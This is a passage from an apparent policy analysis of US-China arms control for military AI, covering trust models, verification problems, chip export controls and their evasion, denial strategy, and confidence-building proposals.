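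States that distrust each other can still adopt measures that do little harm if one side cheats, but such measures also do little to reduce the distrust. Andrew Kydd, quoted in E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*, defines trust as the belief that the other side is willing to reciprocate cooperation. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) showed that states can build this trust with costly signals, provided that trustworthy states will take bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. A greedy China would install a hotline as readily as a security-seeking one, so the hotline would give Washington almost no evidence of which it faces. Opening a drone test range to American observers would be better evidence, because a government that planned to cheat would be less willing to take the risk. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested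 Kydd's theory in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects he predicted, although the student participants had much less to lose than China's leaders would.

Jervis also suggested reducing distrust's effect by dividing one large bargain into many small ones. In the model, this helps because Washington can stop if China cheats, not because the stakes are smaller. If every payoff were a tenth as large, the threshold would still be 0.86, because it depends only on the ratio between payoffs. Suppose the two countries phase in the cap over ten equal steps, China either honours all of them or cheats at the first, and Washington stops if China cheats. Washington's loss if China cheats then falls from 6 to 0.6, while the gain from full restraint stays at 1, so the threshold drops to about 0.38. This works only if Washington can tell whether China has cheated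 on each step before taking the next.

This analysis assumes that Washington prefers mutual restraint to an advantage. If R for the broad cap were 2.5 instead of 4, it would be below the 3 that the United States gets by competing against a restrained China. Competing would then be worth more even if Beijing were certain to comply, so neither Washington's beliefs about China nor any assurance about the PLA would change the choice. An American preference for staying ahead can therefore rule out a cap by itself, although Western debate concentrates on what China wants.

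A government that wants an advantage may still seek it through negotiation. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) distinguishes three aims of arms control, which are disarmament, stability and advantage, and argues that the Nixon administration combined them in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Washington could likewise seek limits on the kinds of military AI in which China is strong. Such limits would raise R for the United States but lower it for China, making Chinese compliance less likely. Similarly, Japan's delegates objected to the American terms at the London naval conference of 1930. They wanted 70% of America's strength in heavy cruisers, and the Americans offered 60%. A Japanese spokesman said that by insisting on the lower figure the Americans seemed to be keeping open the possibility of attack.

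The last complication is that p measures whether China will reciprocate, not whether it has goodwill. In what Jervis called a "deep" security dilemma, both sides would give up expansion in exchange for safety, but technology or their own demands for security prevent that exchange. He added that conciliating a state that cannot be reassured is as dangerous as appeasing an aggressor, even if the state's motives are defensive. Suppose the PLA wants only to avoid defeat near its own coast, and AI-assisted jamming of American satellites is its best chance of doing so. It would probably refuse a ban on such jamming, or sign one and cheat. The same PLA might keep to a rule that people decide on nuclear launches, because it would give up little by doing so. An analyst therefore needs to estimate p separately for each measure, and cannot derive it from a general judgment that China is "defensive"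 or "aggressive".

Beijing makes the same calculation about Washington. A Chinese government that liked mutual restraint best would still compete if it expected the Americans to cheat, so p depends partly on what the United States does. Jervis noted that around 1960 some American analysts wanted the Soviet Union to protect its missiles better. A Soviet leadership that did not fear a disarming first strike could take more chances on cooperation.

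### Why outsiders cannot easily see military AI

Jervis thought that the security dilemma would almost disappear if weapons for defence looked different from weapons for attack. States that wanted only safety could recognize one another, agree to ban offensive weapons, and have warning when a neighbour bought them. Diplomats between the world wars spent much of their time trying to draw this line, but they agreed on little except that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker. The line is even harder to draw for software, because a program that recognizes warships can help a coastal battery defend a harbour or help an invasion fleet clear its path.

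Colin Kahl, formerly the Pentagon's top policy official, describes a "double-distinguishability problem" in his reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a collection by members of an unofficial US-China dialogue. First, AI software with military uses, such as a tool for cyberattacks, may sit on civilian as well as military networks, so an observer cannot tell which programs are weapons. Second, an observer can hardly tell whether something plainly military, such as a drone or a satellite, uses AI, so counting Chinese drones from orbit would not help verify a ban on autonomous ones.

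The history of other technologies that have posed parts of this problem suggests that two properties matter, distinguishability and how widely a country uses the technology. Wide use matters because an inspector who examines a common technology also learns about much else.

| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian versions** | Long-range missiles from the early 1970s: limits without inspections | Warships between the world wars: limits without inspections |
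| **Hard to tell from civilian versions** | Nuclear fuel plants: limits with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons from the 1970s: repeated talks, no limits |

Missile limits became easier to verify once military missiles could be told apart from space rockets. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. The Americans asked for inspections of both, Moscow refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the military missiles stood in hardened silos while space rockets flew from well-known launch centres, so the two governments could agree on limits that each checked with its own satellites.

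By contrast, it became harder to say which satellites were weapons as they took on more civilian and military tasks, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Washington refused, but could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless without revealing too much. Talks in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89 all ended without an agreement. Nuclear fuel plants are just as ambiguous, since the same plant can make material for power stations or bombs. States still let inspectors in, because a visit to an enrichment plant reveals little about a country's tanks or ships.

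Military AI poses arms-control problems similar to those of anti-satellite weapons. Armies use it for targeting, logistics, maintenance and training, and companies use similar software throughout the civilian economy. An inspector who studied the target-recognition program in one Chinese drone might learn how to fool every other PLA system that used it.

### How inspections can endanger the inspected

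Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this conflict between proof and secrecy explains why states so rarely limit their weapons. In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches. The watcher needs enough information to make cheating unattractive, but if it learns too much, it will be tempted to attack or to build weapons that exploit what it has seen. An agreement is possible only if some level of openness gives the watcher enough information without leaving the state it is watching too exposed.

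In the model, a state that cheats gambles that its secret programme will succeed before monitors spot it. Either outcome exposes the programme, since everyone sees the new weapon if it succeeds, and the cheat then loses the rewards of the agreement. If the programme has a 10% chance of succeeding in a given period, and monitors have a 50% chance of spotting one that has not yet succeeded, the total chance of exposure is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 55%. Cheating may be harder to expose with AI than in the model, since a better targeting program can succeed without anyone outside noticing until a war. Without the exposure that comes with success, the chance falls to 45%.

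The main result is that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however much the state could gain by cheating. With good enough monitoring, the other side would learn of any cheating at once and could respond as it would have without an agreement. Signing would therefore leave it no worse off and might save both sides the expense of arming. Neither side would need to trust the other or know its intentions. In the US-China example, S would rise to P and the threshold would fall to zero. On this view, the dispute over what the PLA wants matters so much to arms control because nobody can monitor the PLA closely enough to make judging its intent unnecessary.

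Coe and Vaynman found the same obstacle in three periods. Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections to be sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them for fear of exposing its own military weaknesses. The powers limited large warships instead, because spies could count those in the shipyards. Most Cold War agreements covered only arms that each side could monitor from outside. Iraq is the most worrying case for anyone who studies China. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow it. US intelligence agencies knew Iraq was good at hiding things, so despite having no direct evidence, they concluded that the programmes were continuing.

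Chinese secrecy can be misread in the same way. Coe and Vaynman compare a country with a free press and privately owned factories to one where the government controls the news and the military runs the relevant sites and helps keep the regime in power. Inspections are far more dangerous for the second country because they could reveal corruption or dissent as well as weapons. China is much more like the second country than the United States is. If China refused to admit inspectors, that would therefore be weak evidence that it planned to cheat, though an American who expected cheating would probably take it as confirmation.

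A government's tolerance for inspection can also change. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), leadership transitions and social unrest can create the uncertainty that makes arms control between rivals possible. If she is right, a leadership change in Beijing may affect the prospects for verification as much as any advance in monitoring technology.

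### Proposals for checking limits on military AI

No one has yet produced an AI inspection method that both militaries would accept as conclusive. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare the problem with one that inspectors solved under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Their warheads were arranged differently, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Experts from either country could check such a measurement against an objective standard.

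AI has no equivalent of the neutron count. The nearest candidate is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to break a neural network into parts that people can understand, but Fujimoto and Benz judge it too immature to give evidence that all experts would accept. They want AI researchers and arms-control specialists to develop verification tools together. They suggest that it may be too early for formal limits, and that governments should begin with confidence-building measures. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, also set out steps that governments could take now to improve the chances of later agreements.

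Better interpretability would solve only part of the problem. Inspectors would also need proof that the software they examined was the software in the weapon, and that nobody would replace it after they left. And they would need access to the model itself, which is what the PLA and the Pentagon would least like to show each other.

Several proposals accept weaker verification so that militaries reveal less about their systems. Kahl proposes that the two militaries exchange their principles for testing AI and documents describing the process, but no code. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese contributor to the same collection, wants militaries to keep systematic records of AI failures, such as a drone misidentifying a target. He also argues that states should be able to demonstrate human control, because an operator who nominally approves each strike may have little real chance to intervene. Records could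 help demonstrate this control by showing, for instance, how long operators took over each decision and how often they overruled the machine. But each military would write its own records and could falsify them. Such exchanges can help two sides that already intend to comply, but they would not catch a PLA unit that intended to cheat.

The alternative is to limit what militaries do with AI instead of what they own. The United States and China could agree, for example, that uncrewed aircraft will keep a set distance from crewed ships. A ship's crew could check compliance by radar without knowing whether software or a pilot on shore was flying the aircraft. The drawback is that the other side learns of a violation only after it happens. That may be tolerable when a drone flies too close to a destroyer, but a rule against letting AI launch nuclear weapons would have to prevent even the first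 violation.

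## If the PLA seeks dominance: deterrence and denial

Analysts who think the PLA seeks superiority put p, the chance that Beijing reciprocates American restraint, close to zero. For them, limits on military AI make sense only if the United States can verify compliance, which it mostly cannot. They therefore favour measures that don't need Chinese consent: keeping advanced chips away from the PLA, making a Chinese attack likely to fail, and threatening punishment if one comes.

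### From superiority to denial

The argument has four steps, and each mixes evidence with assumption.

| Step | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The PLA wants AI superiority | Some officers write of overtaking US forces | Those officers speak for the leadership |
| It will exploit American restraint | Beijing cut military channels in 2022 and ignored calls in 2023 | A government that refuses calls will also cheat on limits |
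| Agreements will bind only the United States | No accepted method exists for inspecting military AI | Washington would comply, and Beijing could hide any breach |
| Safety lies in staying ahead and slowing China | US companies design the leading AI chips | The lead can last, and China's response will not cancel the benefit |

The inference that a PLA seeking dominance would cheat on an agreement has the least support. Washington and Beijing have never agreed to cap AI weapons, so there is no record of the PLA keeping or breaking such a cap. Refusing a phone call is also different from secretly building a banned weapon. And a military that wants superiority may still keep an agreement about something it does not need. A PLA that hoped to overtake the US Navy, for example, would have no obvious reason to let software launch its nuclear missiles.

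The claim that agreements would bind only the United States is more convincing for limits on software inside weapons than for limits on visible behaviour. An American journalist or member of Congress might expose a secret US programme, but few people in China could safely do the same. However, American sailors would soon notice if Chinese drones breached an agreement by coming too close to their ships.

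The last step in the argument is the prediction that China will arm whatever Washington does. Analysts who hold the dominance reading therefore see little added harm in pressuring China. In the spiral model, by contrast, a China that wants only safety arms in response to American pressure.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, to advise on AI and national defence. In their March 2021 final report, the commissioners wrote that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to become the world's leader in AI within a decade, a passage quoted in ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation*. That judgment was about China as a whole and does not establish what the PLA would do with the lead.

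The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons* lists its three main reasons: states had no agreed definition of such weapons, they could not easily verify compliance, and America's adversaries would not comply. In a draft quoted in Information Age's *US urged to ignore AI weapons ban*, the commissioners predicted that Russian and Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones". Only the third reason depends on a view of China, since even a treaty between close allies would need a definition and some means of verification.

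NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* also argued that the United States did not need a ban. It said that well-tested autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war if a human authorizes their use, and that existing Pentagon procedures were good enough to ensure this. It found "little evidence" that competitors had equally rigorous procedures. But the PLA publishes little about how it tests weapons, so an outsider would find little evidence even if its procedures were rigorous.

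Still, the commission worried that unchecked use of these weapons could escalate a conflict by accident, and it recommended five ways to reduce the risk:

- The United States should state publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China.
- It should discuss AI and crisis stability with both countries.
- It should develop standards with allies for building, testing and using autonomous weapons.
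- The Pentagon and the Department of Energy should develop ways to verify future agreements.
- The government should fund research on preventing the spread of such weapons, for example through designs that stop an unauthorized user from reprogramming them.

The commission could consistently recommend the nuclear pledge and oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, even though by its own account nobody could verify either one, because the pledge would not require the United States to give anything up. US policy already required the president's explicit authorization for any nuclear use. If China broke its word, the United States would be no worse off than without an agreement. In the model of restraint, S would equal P and the threshold for p would fall to zero. A ban on autonomous weapons would have required the United States to give up weapons it wanted.

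In a footnote, the commissioners warned that some leaders might give a machine launch authority because they trusted it more than their subordinates, and that such a political pledge probably would not change their minds. This concern may apply to China, whose leaders distrust their officers' judgment.

The commission modeled its proposed dialogue with China on the Strategic Security Dialogue between Washington and Moscow. China had resisted an equivalent for nearly a decade, but its experts had recently joined several Track II dialogues on military AI, which the commissioners saw as a possible sign of official interest. They wanted to use the proposed talks to press for rigorous testing and to learn where each side thought a conventional war might escalate. The work with allies also had a competitive purpose, since Washington was to warn them that joining a treaty against autonomous weapons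 could make it harder for their forces to fight beside American ones.

### Controls on AI chips

Export controls are meant to deny China the specialized chips used to train advanced AI models. Training takes thousands of these chips, and the best are American designs. If Chinese laboratories cannot get them, their models should arrive later or perform worse, and so should the military systems built on those models.

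The United States has tightened and loosened its chip export controls several times. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, cut China off from Nvidia's A100 chip. Nvidia then sold China a modified version, the A800, for about a year until BIS blocked that chip too. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reports that the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to meet the US limits, in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later.

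A larger relaxation followed with the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for such chips and began reviewing applications case by case. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the conditions: the sale must not reduce supply for American customers, the Chinese buyer must have screening procedures, and the chips must undergo independent testing in the United States. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

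In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, both on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added some buyers to that list only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

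These approvals are a poor guide to deliveries. The May records mark the chips as "Approved, not shipped", and in July Kessler told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August Beijing was letting in a limited number for ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing required both companies to keep most of their US-licensed chips outside mainland China.

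Chinese companies can also rent computing power from data centres abroad, which BIS moved against in two steps. On 31 May 2026 it confirmed that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences for advanced chips, though Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Trump officials disputed whether a loophole had ever existed. In November it issued a rule on remote access, following scrutiny of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms and that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

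Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units on a BIS scale of processing performance, equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass chips on. At the end of 2026, the United States still bans sales of its best chips to China, considers the next tier case by case, and regulates large-scale rental abroad.

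### CSET's case for limiting compute

The controls cover civilian companies, so their defenders need to show that the PLA benefits from civilian access. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) uses CSET's collection of PLA procurement notices to identify two routes by which American computing power reaches the PLA. The paper appeared shortly before the House Foreign Affairs Committee discussed a set of chip bills.

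One way American-designed chips can help the PLA is through Chinese AI models. Chinese developers trained many such models, including DeepSeek's, on these chips, and PLA units have asked for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In an August 2025 notice, the PLA requested a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another notice was for a system to control a group of uncrewed vehicles. A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training range that connected to DeepSeek and could carry out "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

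The PLA also tries to buy the chips directly. In May 2025 one of its laboratories requested sixteen H100s to model how objects appear to radar-type and infrared sensors. In July 2024 a unit sought 10 million core hours on a supercomputer from a supplier able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. They acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of it the PLA uses, and that many notices require domestic technology.

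Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips for fear of security flaws, but the requests show that some units were willing to try. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo pointed out that advanced AI systems usually use at least a hundred thousand chips, far more than the procurement documents mention, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* reported. Rizzo's point applies to training a leading model from scratch, but the laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s planned to work with existing models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and sixteen chips are plenty for that.

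Small orders are also hard to stop with export controls, because sixteen chips fit in two servers and are easy to smuggle. The controls have a better chance of limiting the models that Chinese laboratories can train, since a laboratory cannot easily hide the purchase of a hundred thousand chips. But they can affect only future models, because the PLA can go on using any model that a company has already released for download.

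To weaken the PLA by limiting the commercial models it can use, Washington has to slow the companies that make them, which also serve hospitals and schools. Some supporters of denial openly accept the effect on civilians. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* (2025) treats any export of advanced AI chips to China as support for its military. McFaul and Bresnick are more cautious, but their reasoning also leads to limits on civilian AI. That reasoning does not depend on the PLA seeking dominance, because fewer chips would hinder a PLA trying to catch up as much as one trying to pull ahead.

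### Whether the controls have slowed the PLA

The most detailed evidence on enforcement comes from WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. Its *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarizes John Costello's study of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Export controls caused failed tenders, shortages and higher costs, but PLA units kept seeking American chips after every new round. Costello describes suppliers using shell companies, suddenly changing their names, and supplying servers with an approved Chinese brand on the case and Nvidia chips inside.

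The A100 appears in 177 of these records, more than any other model. Some may date from before October 2022, when buying it was still legal. The 58 records naming the H100 are better evidence of evasion, because the controls covered that chip almost from its launch. In one case, the PLA's logistics force bought computing time from a commercial provider instead of chips. The military work then runs in an ordinary Chinese data centre, and no shipment crosses a border where an inspector might stop it.

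Billman's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports two national figures that suggest the same mixture of dependence and leakage. CNAS has estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 American chips into China in 2024, which may have supplied up to 40% of the computing power used there to train AI. Epoch AI, a research organization, found that developers had trained more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 on Western hardware. Chinese developers clearly needed foreign chips, so denial could hurt them, but they were still getting them two years after the controls began.

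Bresnick, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, judged that the controls had impeded China's AI ambitions "to some degree". Nobody has estimated how many months they delayed China, let alone the PLA. The failed tenders are the closest evidence, but a unit that failed once may have found another supplier later. Bresnick also doubted that the PLA had enough technically skilled people, and thought its centralized command might prevent it from using AI advice well. Either problem, rather than a lack of chips, could explain a late or disappointing PLA system.

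The effect of US export controls has been even harder to measure since 2026, because Beijing has been restricting imports too. A Chinese laboratory may lack H200 chips because of American policy, Chinese policy or both. On present evidence, the controls have made military AI more expensive and sometimes slower for the PLA to obtain, but the PLA can still get it.

### Making an attack fail, or making it costly

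Battlefield denial deters an attacker by lowering its estimate of success. If Chinese commanders expect cheap drones to sink most of an invasion fleet, they have a reason not to send it, whatever chips the PLA has. Denial requires forces that are in place before the war begins. The threat of retaliation can deter even an attacker that expects to succeed, if it also expects the United States to impose losses greater than the prize is worth. For that, the attacker must believe that Washington would accept the risks of a wider war.

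The Pentagon's *2026 National Defense Strategy*, published in January, includes both deterrence and denial. It plans a "strong denial defense" along the First Island Chain, which runs through Japan, Taiwan and parts of the Philippines and Indonesia. It also promises a modern nuclear deterrent and the ability to strike targets anywhere, including directly from the United States. The public version does not define "denial defense", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Defense Strategy Prioritizes Western Hemisphere. Where Does that Leave the Pacific?* pointed out, so outsiders cannot tell which forces it involves or how much it relies on AI.

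The strategy's stated aims are more modest than the dominance reading might suggest. The American goal is to prevent China from dominating the United States or its allies, and is "not to dominate China; nor is it to strangle or humiliate them". The Pentagon also promises to open more channels to the PLA to reduce the danger of clashes and escalation. CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* (2026) notes that US officials had previously given such reassurances in private, and that wider contacts would reverse a trend from Trump's first term.

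Two weeks earlier, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had signed an AI strategy memorandum with a very different tone (Department of War, 2026). He ordered the armed forces to accelerate "America's Military AI Dominance". He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and said that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Commanders were to receive the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. A monthly Barrier Removal Board could waive any requirement not set by law, and Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers".

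The memorandum set up seven projects. In Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target. Ender's Foundry builds simulations, and Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years". The other three cover deterrence, access to AI models for three million staff, and office work.

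Hegseth named no country in the memorandum, and most of these projects could support a purely defensive plan. But a Chinese analyst who wanted to show that the United States seeks dominance could quote the memorandum directly, whereas American analysts have to infer the PLA's aim from procurement notices and newspaper articles. If the Pentagon truly preferred dominance to mutual restraint, it would refuse a broad arms-control cap even if it trusted the PLA to comply.

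In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain a monopoly on AI far more capable than humans. It would start with cyberattacks on the model's training and, if necessary, bomb data centres. They called this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Their argument depends more on fear of any state's monopoly than on judgments about the PLA, and China could use the same threat to restrain the United States.

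### Objections to denial

In a reply to Sisson, Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that denial confirms China's existing fears. Chinese observers, Xiao writes, see export controls, investment screening and blacklists as an effort to contain China's AI development and preserve American hegemony. Xiao says the resulting mistrust has "severely narrowed" the room for talks on governing AI, and considers this a security dilemma in Herz's sense.

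Supporters of denial can answer that the PLA's ambitions predate the chip controls. In 2017, five years before the controls, General Liu Guozhi called intelligentization a chance to overtake competitors. The controls therefore did not create the programme, but they could have made it more urgent. American reassurance may not help much. CSIS quotes a scholar at the China Institute of International Studies who welcomed the softer language of the 2026 defence strategy but did not think Washington had relaxed its efforts to contain China.

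Xiao would let Washington keep some restrictions, but suggests that both countries define the sensitive areas where they cannot cooperate and then stop expanding them. Analysts who favour denial would find that hard to accept, because Chinese buyers adapt to each rule. After BIS banned the A100, they turned to the A800, and then to rented computing power abroad. A fixed boundary would reassure Beijing, but smugglers and lawyers would also know exactly what they had to get around.

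A more practical objection is that denial pushes China to make its own chips. If Chinese chips became good enough, the United States would lose both the sales and the ability to slow China down. James reported that by August 2026 Chinese chips were taking over the domestic market. McFaul and Bresnick note that Beijing has issued guidance to limit the use of foreign chips, and that the AI company Zhipu is reportedly training models on Huawei chips.

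The usual reply is that China wanted self-sufficiency anyway. American Compass argues that Beijing lets foreign companies into its market only until it has acquired their technology. In 2026, Beijing continued to favour domestic chips after Washington had offered to sell it H200s, which gives this reply some support. But the earlier controls could also explain that choice, if they persuaded Chinese leaders never to depend on American suppliers again. In either case, selling more chips now seems unlikely to restore China's dependence. The better argument for controls is that Chinese laboratories may fall behind while they have to use weaker chips. An earlier CSET policy brief warned that an embargo on AI chips could harm American economic and security interests, and instead recommended better open-source intelligence and narrower controls on high-end chips.

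The last objection is that a government that intends never to relax its chip controls cannot bargain with them. China wants access to chips, so Washington might trade access for Chinese restraint, and before the Beijing summit of May 2026 there were reports that the two governments might discuss this. Supporters of denial answer that without controls Washington would have nothing to trade. They also distrust the exchange because China could keep the chips and later break its promise. Washington could protect itself by releasing chips in small batches, if it could check China's behaviour between them.

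So far Washington has used this leverage mainly for other purposes. None of the conditions BIS published for H200 licences required the PLA to limit anything. In November 2026 Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If so, the administration gave up some denial to protect its relationship with Beijing and obtained no limit on Chinese military AI in return.

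## If the PLA seeks parity: mutual restraint and confidence-building

Analysts who think the PLA is trying to catch up worry more about China's fear than its ambition. A military that expects to lose a war has good reason to avoid starting one by accident. But it also has reason to assume the worst when an American drone swarm appears off its coast, and to let machines react before its officers understand what is happening. Information that made American behaviour easier to interpret would therefore make the PLA safer and calmer, and so less dangerous to the US Navy, without requiring either side to give up weapons.

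Some Chinese statements are consistent with the view that the PLA seeks parity. A contributor to the website China-US Focus argues that both countries invest faster because they fear falling behind. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes a 2021 position paper in which the Chinese government warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. A government can publish such a warning without giving anything up, so it is weak evidence of what the PLA thinks.

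In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz (2026) expects a state to take fewer risks with AI in its nuclear forces if it is confident it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Chinese analysts fear that American AI will find China's missile launchers, so relieving that fear might make the PLA more careful. Horowitz acknowledges that the evidence is thin, because militaries have barely begun to use AI in this way. Like the NSCAI, he warns that leaders who distrust their subordinates may hand control to machines. China's leaders might do this even if they no longer feared the United States.

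### Why talking is easier to justify than limiting forces

If the PLA seeks parity, one could draw the weak conclusion that the two militaries should talk and notify each other of risky activities, or the strong conclusion that they should limit their forces.

The case for confidence-building requires only that both sides want to avoid an accidental war. Even a PLA that wanted supremacy would probably want to avoid one, because it would prefer to choose when to fight. In *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*, published in Breaking Defense, Stokes, Scharre and Josh Wallin could therefore urge Washington to pursue superiority in military AI while working with Beijing on shared risks.

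The strong conclusion holds only if the PLA would be content with equality, and even then the two sides would have to agree on numbers. Suppose the United States had 1,000 autonomous combat aircraft and China had 600. A freeze would keep China behind, while a common ceiling of 1,000 would let China add 400 aircraft and the United States none. A PLA that wanted parity would accept the ceiling and refuse the freeze, and Washington would probably do the opposite.

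Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, observes that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and expects it to behave similarly with AI. If so, the view that the PLA seeks parity supports talks now but implies that Beijing will refuse caps until it has caught up.

Few of the analysts who favour engagement ask for caps. In *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), Perry World House, which Horowitz directs, judges that the treaty-based approach of the superpower era is unlikely to work among three nuclear "peers". It is looking instead for smaller measures on AI and nuclear weapons that Beijing might accept. Emma Ashford went somewhat further in the Atlantic Council's *Build Cooperation Cycles, Not Security Spirals* (2021). She questioned the common assumption that "revisionist"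 states are the main threat to world order, and argued that Washington had put too much effort into its military build-up and too little into confidence-building.

### The main proposals

The fullest list of measures is by Horowitz and Scharre, in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They left arms control aside and presented their measures as ideas to examine, without endorsing any of them. They also gave the drawbacks of each one. These are some of the main measures:

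| Measure | Purpose | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing test procedures | Reduce the pressure to field untested AI | May help a rival build better weapons |
| Joint civilian research on AI safety | Build habits of cooperation, as the US-Soviet space mission of 1975 did | The results may have military uses |
| Code of conduct | Set shared expectations | A state that relies on it is exposed if others cheat |
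| Autonomous incidents agreement | Make uncrewed craft more predictable | States may gain by breaking the rules |
| Marking autonomous craft | Show crews that software is in control | Markings can deceive or confuse |
| Off-limits areas | Keep autonomous craft out of disputed places | Governments may see it as weakening their territorial claims |
| Ban on uncrewed nuclear bombers and submarines | Keep people physically beside the weapons | States that fear a first strike may want such craft |

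The last two measures would restrict forces, so even this cautious list includes part of the strong conclusion. The ban on uncrewed nuclear bombers and submarines avoids the problem with freezes and ceilings because, as far as Horowitz and Scharre knew, no state had deployed either.

In *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, Ulrich Kühn and Heather Williams (2024) ask for more restraint. They start from the view that classical nuclear arms control is dead and that China will not discuss verified limits on its arsenal, so they propose informal agreements about what militaries do. Washington and Beijing might each declare, for example, that they will not attack the other's early-warning satellites or nuclear command networks early in a crisis. The proposal is modeled on declarations at the end of the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow each cut their short-range nuclear weapons without a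 treaty. The Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A ‘Reassurance Spiral’ in US-China Relations* describes a similar process, in which one government takes unilateral steps to encourage steps by the other.

Kühn and Williams insist that the measures must meaningfully constrain states. They suggest limits on producing material for nuclear bombs and a joint pledge to stop testing weapons that attack from low orbit, a capability China demonstrated in 2021. They also want Washington to consider acknowledging that the two countries are vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons. The United States could do this without giving up any weapons, and it would address the fear behind the parity reading, that American forces might one day disarm China. But American allies in the region might then doubt Washington's willingness to defend them.

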